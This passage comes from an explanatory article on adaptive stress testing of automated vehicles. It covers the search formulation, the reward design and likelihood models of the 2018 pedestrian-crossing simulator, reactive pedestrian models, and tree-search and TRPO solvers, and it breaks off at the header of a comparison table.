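# Adaptive stress testing of automated vehicles in pedestrian and traffic scenarios

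## Background: searching a simulator for a car's most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding how an automated system is most likely to fail. A search algorithm repeatedly runs the system in a simulator, disturbs its surroundings at each time step, and looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The tester decides beforehand what counts as a failure, which for an automated vehicle is usually a collision. The disturbances may be a pedestrian's change of pace, another driver's braking, an error in a sensor reading or a pattern of rain. The system under test can be a single module or all of the car's driving software.

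Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for aviation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They used it to search for near mid-air collisions in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, which they first presented at a symposium in 2018.

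### Why road miles and random simulation fall short

Driving a car and counting its crashes is a slow way to learn whether it is safe, because serious crashes are very rare per mile. Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. For a car at the human rate to have only a 5% chance of passing this test, n must be ln(0.05)/ln(R), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

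At least one fleet has now covered nearly that distance. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Engineers can therefore learn a good deal about injuries from mileage once the cars are on the road. Waymo still considers the total too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and the total combines many software releases, which makes it hard to use for approving a particular one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the corresponding rule in ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions. The car must cover a distance calculated with much the same formula without any hazardous behaviour. If hazardous behaviour occurs and is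 severe enough, the engineers have to change the system and start a new test.

A good average can also hide a fault that keeps coming back in one kind of situation. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway on November 5, 2026, even though similar incidents in May had already led to corrective changes. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events would leave no trace in a count of crashes. (A simulator would only have helped if somebody had put construction closures into it.)

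Simulation avoids the danger and most of the expense of road testing, but if a simulator draws its pedestrians and sensor errors at random from realistic distributions, dangerous combinations are about as rare as they are on the road. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that this rarity is the root of the whole problem, because most of the data contain almost no information about the events that matter. They use one in a million as a typical probability for safety-critical behaviour. If one simulated run in a million ended in a collision, a tester would need about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

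In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) compared random sampling with a directed search on the aircraft problem. They ran both methods on 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions that were realistic but already likely to lead to trouble, and gave each method the same computing time on the same laptop. The directed search found near mid-air collisions, and found more when given more time, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

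### The driving stack

A car's driving software is a chain of modules called the driving stack. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. A detection module picks out objects in the data, such as pedestrians and parked vans. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its position and velocity. Trackers smooth out measurement noise, which makes them somewhat slower to register a real change of motion. The prediction module forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, the planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

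Rare events cause problems at several points along this chain. Liu and Feng observe that detectors have to learn dangerous cases from data that contain very few of them, and must miss almost none without raising constant false alarms. The prediction module has to judge how likely a rare but dangerous move is, because the car will be unprepared if the estimate is too low and overly cautious if it is too high. Errors also pass from one module to the next. A position error of a few centimetres is usually harmless, but it may matter a great deal when the planner has to treat a pedestrian as either on the kerb or in the road.

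In the first experiments on cars, Koren and colleagues used a simple tracker and a car-following formula instead of a full driving stack. They added noise directly to the pedestrians' true positions and velocities and passed the result through the tracker. The formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which the gap is closing. On an empty road, it accelerates the car toward a desired speed, more gently as the car approaches that speed. Behind another vehicle, it computes a desired gap, which is longer when the car is going faster or closing in, and the car brakes harder the further the actual gap falls below the desired one. For the pedestrian tests, the team treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The IDM does not predict what anyone will do next, so it is much easier to make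 fail than a commercial driving system.

### What the search looks for

A tester could look for any failure, which is called falsification, or estimate the overall probability of failure, which matters most for certification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) places adaptive stress testing (AST) between these two tasks, as a search for the single most likely failure.

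The search targets likely failures because failures in general are too easy to find. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve across the centre line at the last moment, when no driver could avoid it. A collision that needs only a slightly hurried pedestrian and ordinary sensor noise is far more useful to an engineer.

To state the problem exactly, let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, meaning everything that affects what happens next, including the internal memory of the car's software. Let xₜ be the disturbance at that step, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be its probability under the likelihood model, the tester's description of how ordinary or unusual each disturbance is. E is the set of states that count as failures. For a run that ends at step n, the problem is

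$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in E.$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. Pedestrians don't quite fit this assumption, since someone who hesitates now will probably still be hesitating a tenth of a second later. To capture this, a modeller has to include the hesitation in the state. Most disturbances are also continuous, so p is a probability density and the product only ranks trajectories against each other. For example, one near mid-air collision that Lee and colleagues found has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is not its probability.

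*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two uses for finding the most likely failure. It exposes a way of failing that engineers can then fix, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. I would rely much more on the first use.

The probability of the most likely failure found is a ceiling for every other failure trajectory only if the search has found the best solution. The same paper warns that the search can stop at a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. Even a correct ceiling applies only to individual trajectories, and a thousand slightly less likely ones can add up to a larger risk than the most likely one.

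### The loop of solver, simulator and reward

AST treats this as a series of decisions and uses methods from reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent in some state picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a next state whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Reinforcement learning algorithms use trial and error to find a policy with a high total reward.

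In AST the agent is the testing algorithm, or solver, and its actions are the disturbances. The car's software is part of the environment and normally stays fixed throughout the test. At each step the solver picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the car react, and returns two facts: how probable the disturbance was, and whether a failure has occurred. A reward function turns them into one number, and the solver uses that number to choose better disturbances later. The simulator has to offer only three functions:

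- **Initialise** resets the simulation to a given starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the disturbance's probability and whether the new state is a failure.
- **Is-terminal** reports whether the run is over, because of a failure or because time has run out.

A rollout is one run from the starting state to the end. Koren and colleagues measured computation by the number of calls to the step function, since the simulator update was the bottleneck.

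In its ideal form, with a time limit of T steps, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_t \in E \\ -\infty & \text{if } s_t \notin E \text{ and } t \ge T \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards up, while the likelihood of a trajectory is a product:

$$\log p(x_0 \mid s_0) + \dots + \log p(x_{n-1} \mid s_{n-1}) = \log\big[\,p(x_0 \mid s_0) \cdots p(x_{n-1} \mid s_{n-1})\,\big]$$

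A logarithm rises with its argument, so the sequence of disturbances with the largest sum of log probabilities also has the largest product of probabilities. For example, if three disturbances have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the natural logarithms are about −0.69, −2.30 and −1.61. Their sum is about −4.61, the logarithm of the probabilities' product, 0.01. This works only if every step carries equal weight, so Lee and colleagues switch off the discount that reinforcement learning often applies to later rewards.

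With this reward, any run that ends in a failure scores higher than any run that does not, and likelier failures score higher than less likely ones. But the infinite penalty gives a run in which the car stops 30 metres short of the pedestrian the same score as one in which it misses by a few centimetres, so the solver gets no guidance until it finds its first collision. The crossing tests therefore use a large finite penalty that grows with the distance remaining between the car and the pedestrian, and replace the log-probability with a simpler score of how unusual each disturbance is. The finite penalty has to outweigh the likelihood the solver gives up by forcing a collision. Otherwise, the best-scoring choice is to let the pedestrian cross normally and accept the penalty.

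### Why the simulator can stay a black box

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Driving software with large neural networks fits that description even for the company that wrote it. ACAS X was a more literal black box for the aircraft researchers, because the US Federal Aviation Administration gave it to them as a compiled program that kept its own memory between calls and offered no way to read that memory.

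A Markov decision process requires the current state, but part of a simulated car's state is hidden in its memory. Two cars with the same position and speed will behave differently if their trackers hold different estimates of where a pedestrian is. The search can handle this by controlling every source of randomness in the simulator. The same starting state and sequence of disturbances then always lead to the same state, including its hidden parts, so the sequence x₀, …, xₜ₋₁ can identify sₜ. The solver never has to read the state, and can return to it by resetting the simulator and replaying the sequence.

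The search can control the disturbances indirectly. Lee and colleagues had their solver choose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The simulator then drew disturbances from its own distributions, and a given seed at a given point always produced the same draw. AST can therefore work with a large simulator made of many separate components without collecting the state of each one, and a list of seeds is enough to reproduce a failure. Replaying the seeds takes extra simulation steps, which matters little in a fast simulator but considerably in a slow one. Replay also becomes unreliable if the seeds don't control all the randomness, for example if the outcome depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first.

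A black-box search cannot prove that a failure does not exist. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically about a model of the system, sometimes can, but it has difficulty with systems as large as a driving stack. In the main two-aircraft experiment by Lee and colleagues, the search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. For the other 82, they could not tell whether none was reachable from the starting positions or the search had missed one.

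## The pedestrian crossing test: what is disturbed and how likelihood is scored

Koren and colleagues kept their 2018 test simple, mainly to show the difference between two search algorithms. An automated car approaches a marked crosswalk on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction. There is no other traffic, and the car's desired speed is 25 mph (11.17 m/s). Several later studies reused the same road, car and pedestrians, so the test's modelling choices affect much of what researchers have since found by applying AST to cars.

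### The road and the six disturbances

The simulator measures positions from the centre of the car's lane, in the middle of the crosswalk. The x-axis runs along the road in the direction of travel, and the y-axis runs across it. There are three starting layouts. A single pedestrian starts 2 m to the side of the lane's centre in the first and 4 m to the side in the second. In the third, two pedestrians walk toward each other, one from 2 m on the near side and one from 5 m on the far side. All pedestrians start by walking straight across at 1.4 m/s, though the paper also gives the speed as 1.5 m/s. A pedestrian who starts at 4 m and keeps walking should already meet the car, so the solver needs to change that walk very little, whereas it has to change the walk from 2 m considerably.

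The group later released its code as the AST Toolbox. In its *toy_av_simulator* module, each simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the car starts 35 m before the crosswalk, which it reaches after about 3.1 seconds if it does not brake. A collision occurs when a pedestrian is less than 2.5 m from the car's position along the road and less than 1.4 m from it across the road.

At every step the solver sets six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are accelerations, one along the road and one across it. The other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian, one for each of the two components of position and velocity. The accelerations change the pedestrian's actual motion, while the errors change only the measurements that reach the car's software. A collision can therefore result from the pedestrian's motion, measurement errors or both.

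AST Toolbox's *Tutorial* limits the accelerations to 1 m/s² in either direction and the errors for a single pedestrian to 3 metres in position or 3 m/s in velocity. A 3-metre error is enough to move a pedestrian from the pavement to the middle of the road, so these limits do little to keep the test realistic, and its realism depends almost entirely on the likelihood model.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) rejects testing only pedestrians who cross in straight lines at various speeds, because a real pedestrian's path may lead into a sensor's blind spot or provoke unsafe behaviour that no straight path would. Allowing other paths takes much more computing because the search is much larger, with six numbers to choose at each of 50 steps, or 300 for a single pedestrian.

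### From a measurement to the brakes

The noisy measurements go to an alpha-beta tracker. In its standard form, this tracker moves its last position estimate p̂ forward at the estimated velocity v̂ and compares the prediction with the measured position z. It then corrects both estimates by a fixed share of the difference r:

$$r = z - (\hat p + \hat v\,\Delta t), \qquad \hat p_{\text{new}} = \hat p + \hat v\,\Delta t + \alpha r, \qquad \hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v + \frac{\beta}{\Delta t}\,r$$

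Koren and colleagues set α to 0.85 and β to 0.005. For example, suppose the lane is 3 m wide, so that the kerb is at y = −1.50 m. A pedestrian at −1.60 m is walking toward the road at 1.4 m/s, and the tracker's estimates are exactly right. One step later the pedestrian is at −1.46 m, just inside the road. If the solver adds an error of −0.34 m, the measured position is −1.80 m. The tracker predicted −1.46 m, so r is −0.34 m. The new velocity estimate is 1.4 − 0.05 × 0.34, or about 1.38 m/s. The new position estimate is −1.46 − 0.85 × 0.34, or about −1.75 m, which is 25 cm behind the kerb even though the pedestrian is already in the road.

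So 85% of a position error passes into the tracker's position estimate. Its velocity estimate adjusts much more slowly. After a sudden change of pace, it takes about 12 seconds to make up half the difference, which is longer than the whole test. This is fairly harmless because the position corrections are so strong. If the pedestrian stops dead, the position estimate ends up only about 2.5 cm off. The standard tracker also uses only measured positions. If the crossing simulator does the same, the two velocity errors have no effect on the car, and the solver does best to leave them at zero.

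The tracker's estimates go to the modified IDM. Its formula, adapted from highway-env's *Behavior* page (highway-env is an open-source driving simulator), is

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(g^*/g)^2, \qquad g^* = g_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, g the gap to whatever is ahead, g* the desired gap and Δv the closing speed. The AST Toolbox uses a maximum acceleration a of 3 m/s², a comfortable deceleration b of 2 m/s², a minimum gap g₀ of 4 m, a time gap T of 1.5 seconds and an exponent δ of 4. It also caps braking at 9 m/s².

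A pedestrian crossing the road has almost no speed along it, so the closing speed is the car's speed. At 11.17 m/s, the desired gap g* is 4 + 16.8 + 25.5, or about 46 m. With a pedestrian in the road 30 m ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of 7.1 m/s², which is very hard braking. At distances below about 27 m, the deceleration reaches the cap.

This applies only when the pedestrian's estimated position is in the road. Otherwise, the car follows the rule for an empty road. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* sets the gap to a very large value in that case, such as 1,000 m, which makes the last term vanish. The car's response therefore jumps from nothing to nearly an emergency stop when the estimated position crosses the kerb line. In the example above, the false position keeps the car at full speed for one more step, or 1.1 m of road. Repeating the error at each step would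 delay the car's response further.

Even with perfect measurements, the car cannot avoid every collision. At the maximum braking rate, it needs 6.9 m to stop from 11.17 m/s. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is less than about 9.4 m from the crosswalk, it cannot brake in time to stay out of the 2.5 m collision zone. At that speed, the car covers 9.4 m in 0.84 seconds. A human driver would probably have noticed someone striding toward the kerb and slowed down earlier. Koren and colleagues say that their modified IDM is not a safe driver and was not meant to be one. They wanted a system with faults that AST could find.

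### The likelihood model

Koren and colleagues model likelihood with a Gaussian distribution that has a mean of zero for all six numbers, so the expected pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity and the expected sensor makes no error. The six numbers are independent of each other and of everything that happened before. Three parameters set their spread: 0.01 for lateral acceleration, 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and 0.1 for each measurement error.

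The size of a disturbance x under this model is its Mahalanobis distance M, which divides each component by its standard deviation σᵢ before combining them:

$$M = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} \left(\frac{x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

A position error of one standard deviation and nothing else gives M = 1.

The paper doesn't make clear whether its three parameters are standard deviations or variances. It writes them as σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation, but describes them as the diagonal elements of the covariance matrix, which are variances (squared standard deviations). If 0.1 is a variance, the standard deviation of a position error is 0.32 m. The 0.34 m error that hid the pedestrian then has M = 1.1, and its probability density is 56% of the density of no error. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the same error has M = 3.4 and a relative density of 0.3%, which makes it rare rather than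 routine.

The *example_av_reward* source code in AST Toolbox treats the numbers as variances and assigns the smaller one to acceleration across the road. "Lateral" therefore means sideways from the driver's point of view, which is straight ahead for the pedestrian. The standard deviations are 0.1 m/s² for speeding up or slowing down while crossing and 0.32 m/s² for veering along the road. This makes a change of pace less likely in the model than a swerve of the same size, though the opposite seems true of people at a kerb. The calculations below use these values.

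Engineers can replace the Gaussian assumed for sensor noise with a distribution learned from data. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes this approach, followed by a search for likely failures using AST. Pedestrian behavior is harder to measure because it depends on what the car does.

### The practical reward

The 2018 reward keeps the three cases of the ideal one but changes two of them:

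$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if time runs out} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The distance is measured in metres from the car to the nearest pedestrian. The penalty easily outweighs what the solver can lose by using unlikely disturbances. With the toolbox's limits, M for one pedestrian cannot exceed about 22 in a step, so the solver would lose only about 312 points even over 100 steps of the most extreme disturbances.

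The distance term uses the distance at the end of the run, not the closest approach. If the car misses the pedestrian by a few centimetres and drives on at full speed for two seconds, it ends the run about 22 m away, for a penalty of 32,000. If it instead brakes and ends the run stopped 4 m from the pedestrian, the penalty is 14,000. Early in the search, the penalty therefore favours stopped cars with people near them over near misses at speed. This may be one reason *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports so many failures in which a pedestrian walks up to a car that has already stopped.

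The reward has changed over the years, so a score from the 2018 paper cannot be compared with one from the later work. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced −log(1+M) with −M and made both penalties ten times larger. (Their paper prints the penalty constants with an extra minus sign, which would turn the penalty into a bonus; the toolbox code has the correct sign.) Corso, Du and colleagues used −M with the original penalties. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) also uses −M, and drops the distance term in its two harder scenarios to test whether the search can succeed without it. The toolbox's tutorial still describes a logarithm in its text, but its code uses −M.

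### Why the score is not the likelihood

None of these versions matches the Gaussian model they are supposed to represent. The log density of a Gaussian is a constant minus M²/2. Over a run of fixed length, the constants are the same for every sequence of disturbances, so the most likely sequence has the smallest sum of M²/2. The search instead minimises the sum of log(1+M) or the sum of M, either of which can rank two sequences differently from the Gaussian model.

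In one run of four simulation steps, the solver applies a single large disturbance with M = 4 and leaves the other three steps undisturbed. In another, it applies a small disturbance with M = 1 at each step. The table also includes a more physical case, a pedestrian slowing from 1 m/s to a stop. Braking at 1 m/s² takes ten steps with M = 10 each, while braking at 0.25 m/s² takes forty steps with M = 2.5 each.

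| Sequence of disturbances | Gaussian log-likelihood, −M²/2 | 2018 score, −log(1+M) | Later score, −M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with M = 4, then three steps with none | −8 | −1.61 | −4 |
| Four with M = 1 | −2 | −2.77 | −4 |
| Pedestrian stops within 1 second, then 3 seconds with none | −500 | −24.0 | −100 |
| Pedestrian stops over 4 seconds | −125 | −50.1 | −100 |

Under the Gaussian model, the log-likelihood of the four small disturbances is 6 higher than that of the single large one, which makes them about 400 times as likely. The 2018 score is higher for the large one, and the later score, −M, is the same for both. Similarly, the model makes a gentle stop by the pedestrian far more likely than an abrupt one, but the 2018 score is higher for the abrupt stop and −M is the same for both.

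The difference comes from how fast each penalty grows with the size of the disturbance. Squaring penalises large disturbances disproportionately, so the best sequence spreads the effort over many steps. The logarithm flattens out, so making an already violent disturbance more violent adds very little penalty. Plain −M is neutral between spreading and concentrating the effort when only one component is involved, but with several components it favours combining them in the same step. A one-standard-deviation swerve and a one-standard-deviation sensor error have a total penalty of 1.41 if they happen in the same step and 2 if they happen in different steps, while the Gaussian penalises both cases equally.

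In the 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues recommend a step reward proportional to the log-probability of the disturbance, but they use the Mahalanobis distance, M, in their crosswalk example. This would be easy to correct because the toolbox code computes M² before taking the square root. Omitting the square root and halving the result would give the Gaussian log-likelihood up to a constant. They may have preferred M because M² varies over a much wider range, from 0 to about 470 in a single step, and learning algorithms often perform poorly with such large swings. Such practical compromises are common. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, for example, notes that a weighted probability term may be easier to optimise than an objective that counts probability only after a failure.

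The collisions are still real within the simulator, and a tester can rank those the search found again by their exact likelihood. But re-ranking cannot recover a gentler collision that the search missed because the reward scored a violent one higher. With the 2018 reward, it is safer to call the result a high-scoring collision than the most likely one.

### How well the model describes pedestrians

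With a corrected reward, the search finds the most likely failure under the Gaussian model, so the usefulness of the result depends on whether the model resembles how people move. Corso and colleagues note that such a model can come from expert knowledge or from data. For the crossing test, however, Koren and colleagues simply chose the accelerations so that pedestrians would cross the street with some sideways movement.

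Without a solver, the model's pedestrians barely change speed. Each step adds a small random change, but the changes are independent and mostly cancel out. After five seconds, the standard deviation of the walking speed is about 0.07 m/s. Nearly everyone who started at 1.4 m/s is still walking at between 1.26 and 1.54 m/s, whether or not a car is coming. Stopping within five seconds would take a change of about 20 standard deviations, so in practice it never happens.

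The scores have the same problem. In the toolbox's tutorial, the pedestrian starts at 1 m/s, and the best collision should score around −100. The table shows that stopping from 1 m/s also lowers the score by 100, so by this measure, stopping to let the car pass is about as unusual as getting hit by it.

Starting conditions raise a similar issue. Koren and Kochenderfer later let the search begin anywhere within a range, with the pedestrian's speed between 0 and 2 m/s, the car's between 8.34 and 13.96 m/s, and the car between 26.25 and 43.75 m from the crosswalk. They draw the starting conditions uniformly, and the reward doesn't account for how common each one is. It therefore penalizes a pedestrian for speeding up to 2 m/s on the way, but not for starting at that speed.

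Koren and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a realistic distribution could depend on where the pedestrian and the car are and on how attentive the pedestrian is, and left this to future work. Studies of real crossings suggest what is missing, and Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) collected ten patterns from them in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. People slow down or pause at the kerb to judge the traffic. After a long wait, they accept gaps they would have refused earlier. They are more willing to cross when the car will take longer to arrive. For the same arrival time, some studies find them more willing when the car is faster, presumably because it is then further away. They cross earlier in front of a car that approaches slowly or stops well short of the crosswalk. Once in the road, they may turn back, run or step out of the way. On a road with several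 lanes, they tend to cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy.

Almost all of these patterns depend on the car. The Gaussian model uses the same distribution whether the car is 5 m or 50 m away, so no choice of variances can reproduce that dependence.

### Pedestrian models that react to the car

Wang, Ebel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a pedestrian model in the CARLA driving simulator, without programming hesitation or impatience into it. The model has human-like limits. It perceives at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 m, and estimates their distances with error. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses between stopping, walking, running and stepping back, and a change of movement begins after a delay that averages 0.35 seconds. During training, it receives +40 for reaching the other side and −120 for being hit, with smaller penalties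 for time, effort and near misses.

The trained model showed all ten patterns, at least in direction. Over 6,000 simulated crossings, the odds of hesitating rose by a factor of 11.7 with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic. When the researchers repeatedly offered the model a gap it had first refused, it became more likely to accept the longer it had waited. But they checked several patterns only for the right trend, and the times at which the model started to cross did not match the human data exactly. A tester can use a model like this to see that hesitation is ordinary. The model is much less reliable for judging whether one hesitation is three times as likely as another, and AST's ranking depends on relative likelihoods of that kind.

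*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the pedestrian's behaviour can matter. It compares COMMOTIONS, a model of human perception, decision and movement whose parameters vary between simulated individuals, with CARLA's built-in walker, which follows a path and makes only simple evasive movements. Both crossed in front of two automated cars, one driven by CARLA's own controller and the other by Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The cars approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h and were 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away when the pedestrian appeared.

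The COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions with either car, while the built-in walker had several, mostly when the car was 10 or 14 seconds away. About 10% of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed before the car when it was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did when it was 18 seconds away. They started 2 m back from the kerb, so these times are longer than the gaps people judge at the roadside. The built-in walker showed no clear trend, and often crossed in front of the CARLA-controlled car even when it was 6 seconds away.

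CARLA's controller doesn't actively yield to pedestrians, which is a serious fault in a car, but there were no collisions because the simulated pedestrians behaved sensibly. Testing with realistic pedestrians can therefore miss faults that unrealistic ones would expose, so Wang, Dogar and colleagues looked for close calls, in which the pedestrian and the car passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart. They sampled 100 pedestrians and searched for each one's most dangerous timing. Eight produced a close call, mostly with 6 to 10 seconds to go, and only in some of the repeated runs. The search minimised the time between the two passing and did not weigh how likely each encounter was, so it resembles AST without the likelihood term.

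The researchers then tuned the distance at which the CARLA car starts an emergency stop, once using the close calls and once using an exaggerated jaywalker that dashes, freezes and doubles back. They tested both versions on the same 100 COMMOTIONS encounters, and both kept the separation above 1.5 seconds every time. But the version tuned on the jaywalker braked abruptly in 38% of the encounters and lost an average of 0.25 seconds per encounter, compared with 17% and 0.05 seconds for the version tuned on the close calls. This is only one parameter in a simple controller, but it illustrates how unrealistic tests may lead engineers to fix a problem that hardly exists and make the car worse at ordinary driving.

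COMMOTIONS still leaves out groups, cultural norms and eye contact. Wang, Ebel and colleagues also did not let their pedestrian model see traffic lights, and they trained it among vehicles that were not programmed to yield to pedestrians. Both models would need more work before a tester could use them to estimate probabilities for a particular city.

Models of pedestrian behaviour suggest a better set of disturbances. A solver could disturb the causes of the pedestrian's movements, such as an error in judging the car's distance, a slow reaction or the choice of individual, instead of the movements themselves. In the model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues, the movement delay has a mean of 0.35 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, so a delay of 0.65 seconds would have M = 2. The model would then determine the pedestrian's movements. The solver could still cause a collision, but only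 through mistakes that people plausibly make.

Such a change could easily alter which failure is scored as most likely. The Gaussian model gives no penalty to a pedestrian who walks into the road at a constant pace, directly in front of the car. An attentive person would rarely do that, but a person looking at a phone might, and a better model could include both. If one pedestrian in 100 paid no attention to traffic (an invented figure), choosing that pedestrian would add log(0.01), or about −4.6, to the score once at the start of the run, and the steady walk would bring no further penalty. The collision would still be a possible failure, but collisions that the Gaussian model treats as almost impossible could score as high or higher.

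One of these is the pedestrian who starts to cross, retreats and tries again. In the model of Wang, Ebel and colleagues, a pedestrian who turns back goes from 1.2 m/s forward to 2 m/s backward. The later AST reward would subtract 320 points for that change of speed, about three times the penalty for the best collision in the toolbox's tutorial. Yet this is a documented human reaction, and the modified IDM handles it badly because the car speeds up again as soon as the pedestrian is back on the kerb.

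## How the search finds collisions: tree search, learned policies and Go-Explore

With one pedestrian and 50 simulation steps, the solver must choose 300 numbers, guided only by the reward. In 2018 Koren and colleagues compared two solvers on the crossing test: Monte Carlo tree search, which Lee and colleagues had already used on aircraft, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network did better, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Later studies found that the network's success depends heavily on how much guidance the reward gives.

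### Tree search through random seeds

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a record of its earlier choices in the form of a tree. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the root is the starting state, each branch is a random seed, and each node stands for the sequence of seeds that leads to it. One iteration runs the simulation from start to finish:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm picks a seed, advances the simulator by one step and moves to the next node. It repeats this for as long as it stays inside the tree.
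2. When it reaches a sequence of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node for it.
3. From there it draws seeds at random until there is a failure or time runs out.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average return of every seed it picked inside the tree.

With so many possible seeds, an algorithm that could draw a new one every time would almost never repeat a seed, so it would learn little about what any of them leads to. Progressive widening prevents this by limiting how many seeds are tried at each node. After N visits to a node, the algorithm may add a new seed there only if it has tried fewer than kN^α. With k and α both set to 0.5, as in the 2020 crossing experiments, a node gets its second seed on the fifth visit and its third on the seventeenth, and has 23 after 2,000 visits.

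When the rule does not allow a new seed, the algorithm picks the existing seed x with the highest value of

$$Q(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_x}}$$

where Q(x) is the average return after choosing x, Nₓ is the number of times the algorithm has tried x at this node, and c sets the strength of the second term. That term is a bonus for seeds with few trials, since their averages are unreliable. In the 2020 experiments c was 100, so a seed tried once in 2,000 visits had a bonus of about 276 points. Ending the run one metre closer to the pedestrian was worth at least 1,000 points when the reward included the distance. With those settings, the search mostly returns to whatever has already brought the car and the pedestrian together.

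The best run often depends heavily on the random seeds at the end, which the tree does not store, so Lee and colleagues separately record the best complete sequence.

Neighboring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so an algorithm that searches through seeds cannot slightly adjust a disturbance that is almost right. It can only draw another seed.

### A policy trained by trust region optimisation

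Koren and colleagues use a neural network that produces disturbances directly. At each step, the network receives each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The solver draws the pedestrians' accelerations and the measurement errors from this distribution. Training also adjusts the standard deviations, but they are separate parameters that do not depend on the situation.

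At first the draws are close to random. After each batch of 4,000 simulation steps, the training algorithm estimates an advantage A for every disturbance in the batch. The advantage is how much better the run went after that disturbance than the network's runs usually go from the same state. For example, runs from a certain state might lose 15,000 points on average, while a run in which the pedestrian slowed down lost only 12,000. Slowing down in that state then has an advantage of about 3,000, so the algorithm makes it more probable.

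Large changes are risky because the batch describes only how the old policy behaved. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore limits the size of each change:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x\mid s)}\,A(s,x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right]\le \delta$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s. The ratio measures how much more likely a disturbance is under the new policy than under the old one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If only the mean moves, it equals half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Koren and colleagues report a step size of 0.1. If that is the limit δ, one update can shift the mean by up to about 0.45 standard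 deviations.

Training can adjust a mean gradually, which it cannot do with a seed. If a slight swerve helps cause a collision, the next update can make the swerve slightly larger or smaller. If a measurement error does not contribute to the collision, training can bring its mean and standard deviation close to zero.

### What the 2018 comparison measured

Koren and colleagues ran both solvers on the three crossing layouts. They reported the number of calls to the simulator's step function and the score of the resulting collision, where zero is the best possible. The calls-per-run column below divides their tree search figure by 100, for a reason explained after the table.

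| Layout | Tree search, reported calls | Tree search, calls per run | Neural policy, calls | Tree search, score | Tree search, score without noise | Neural policy, score |
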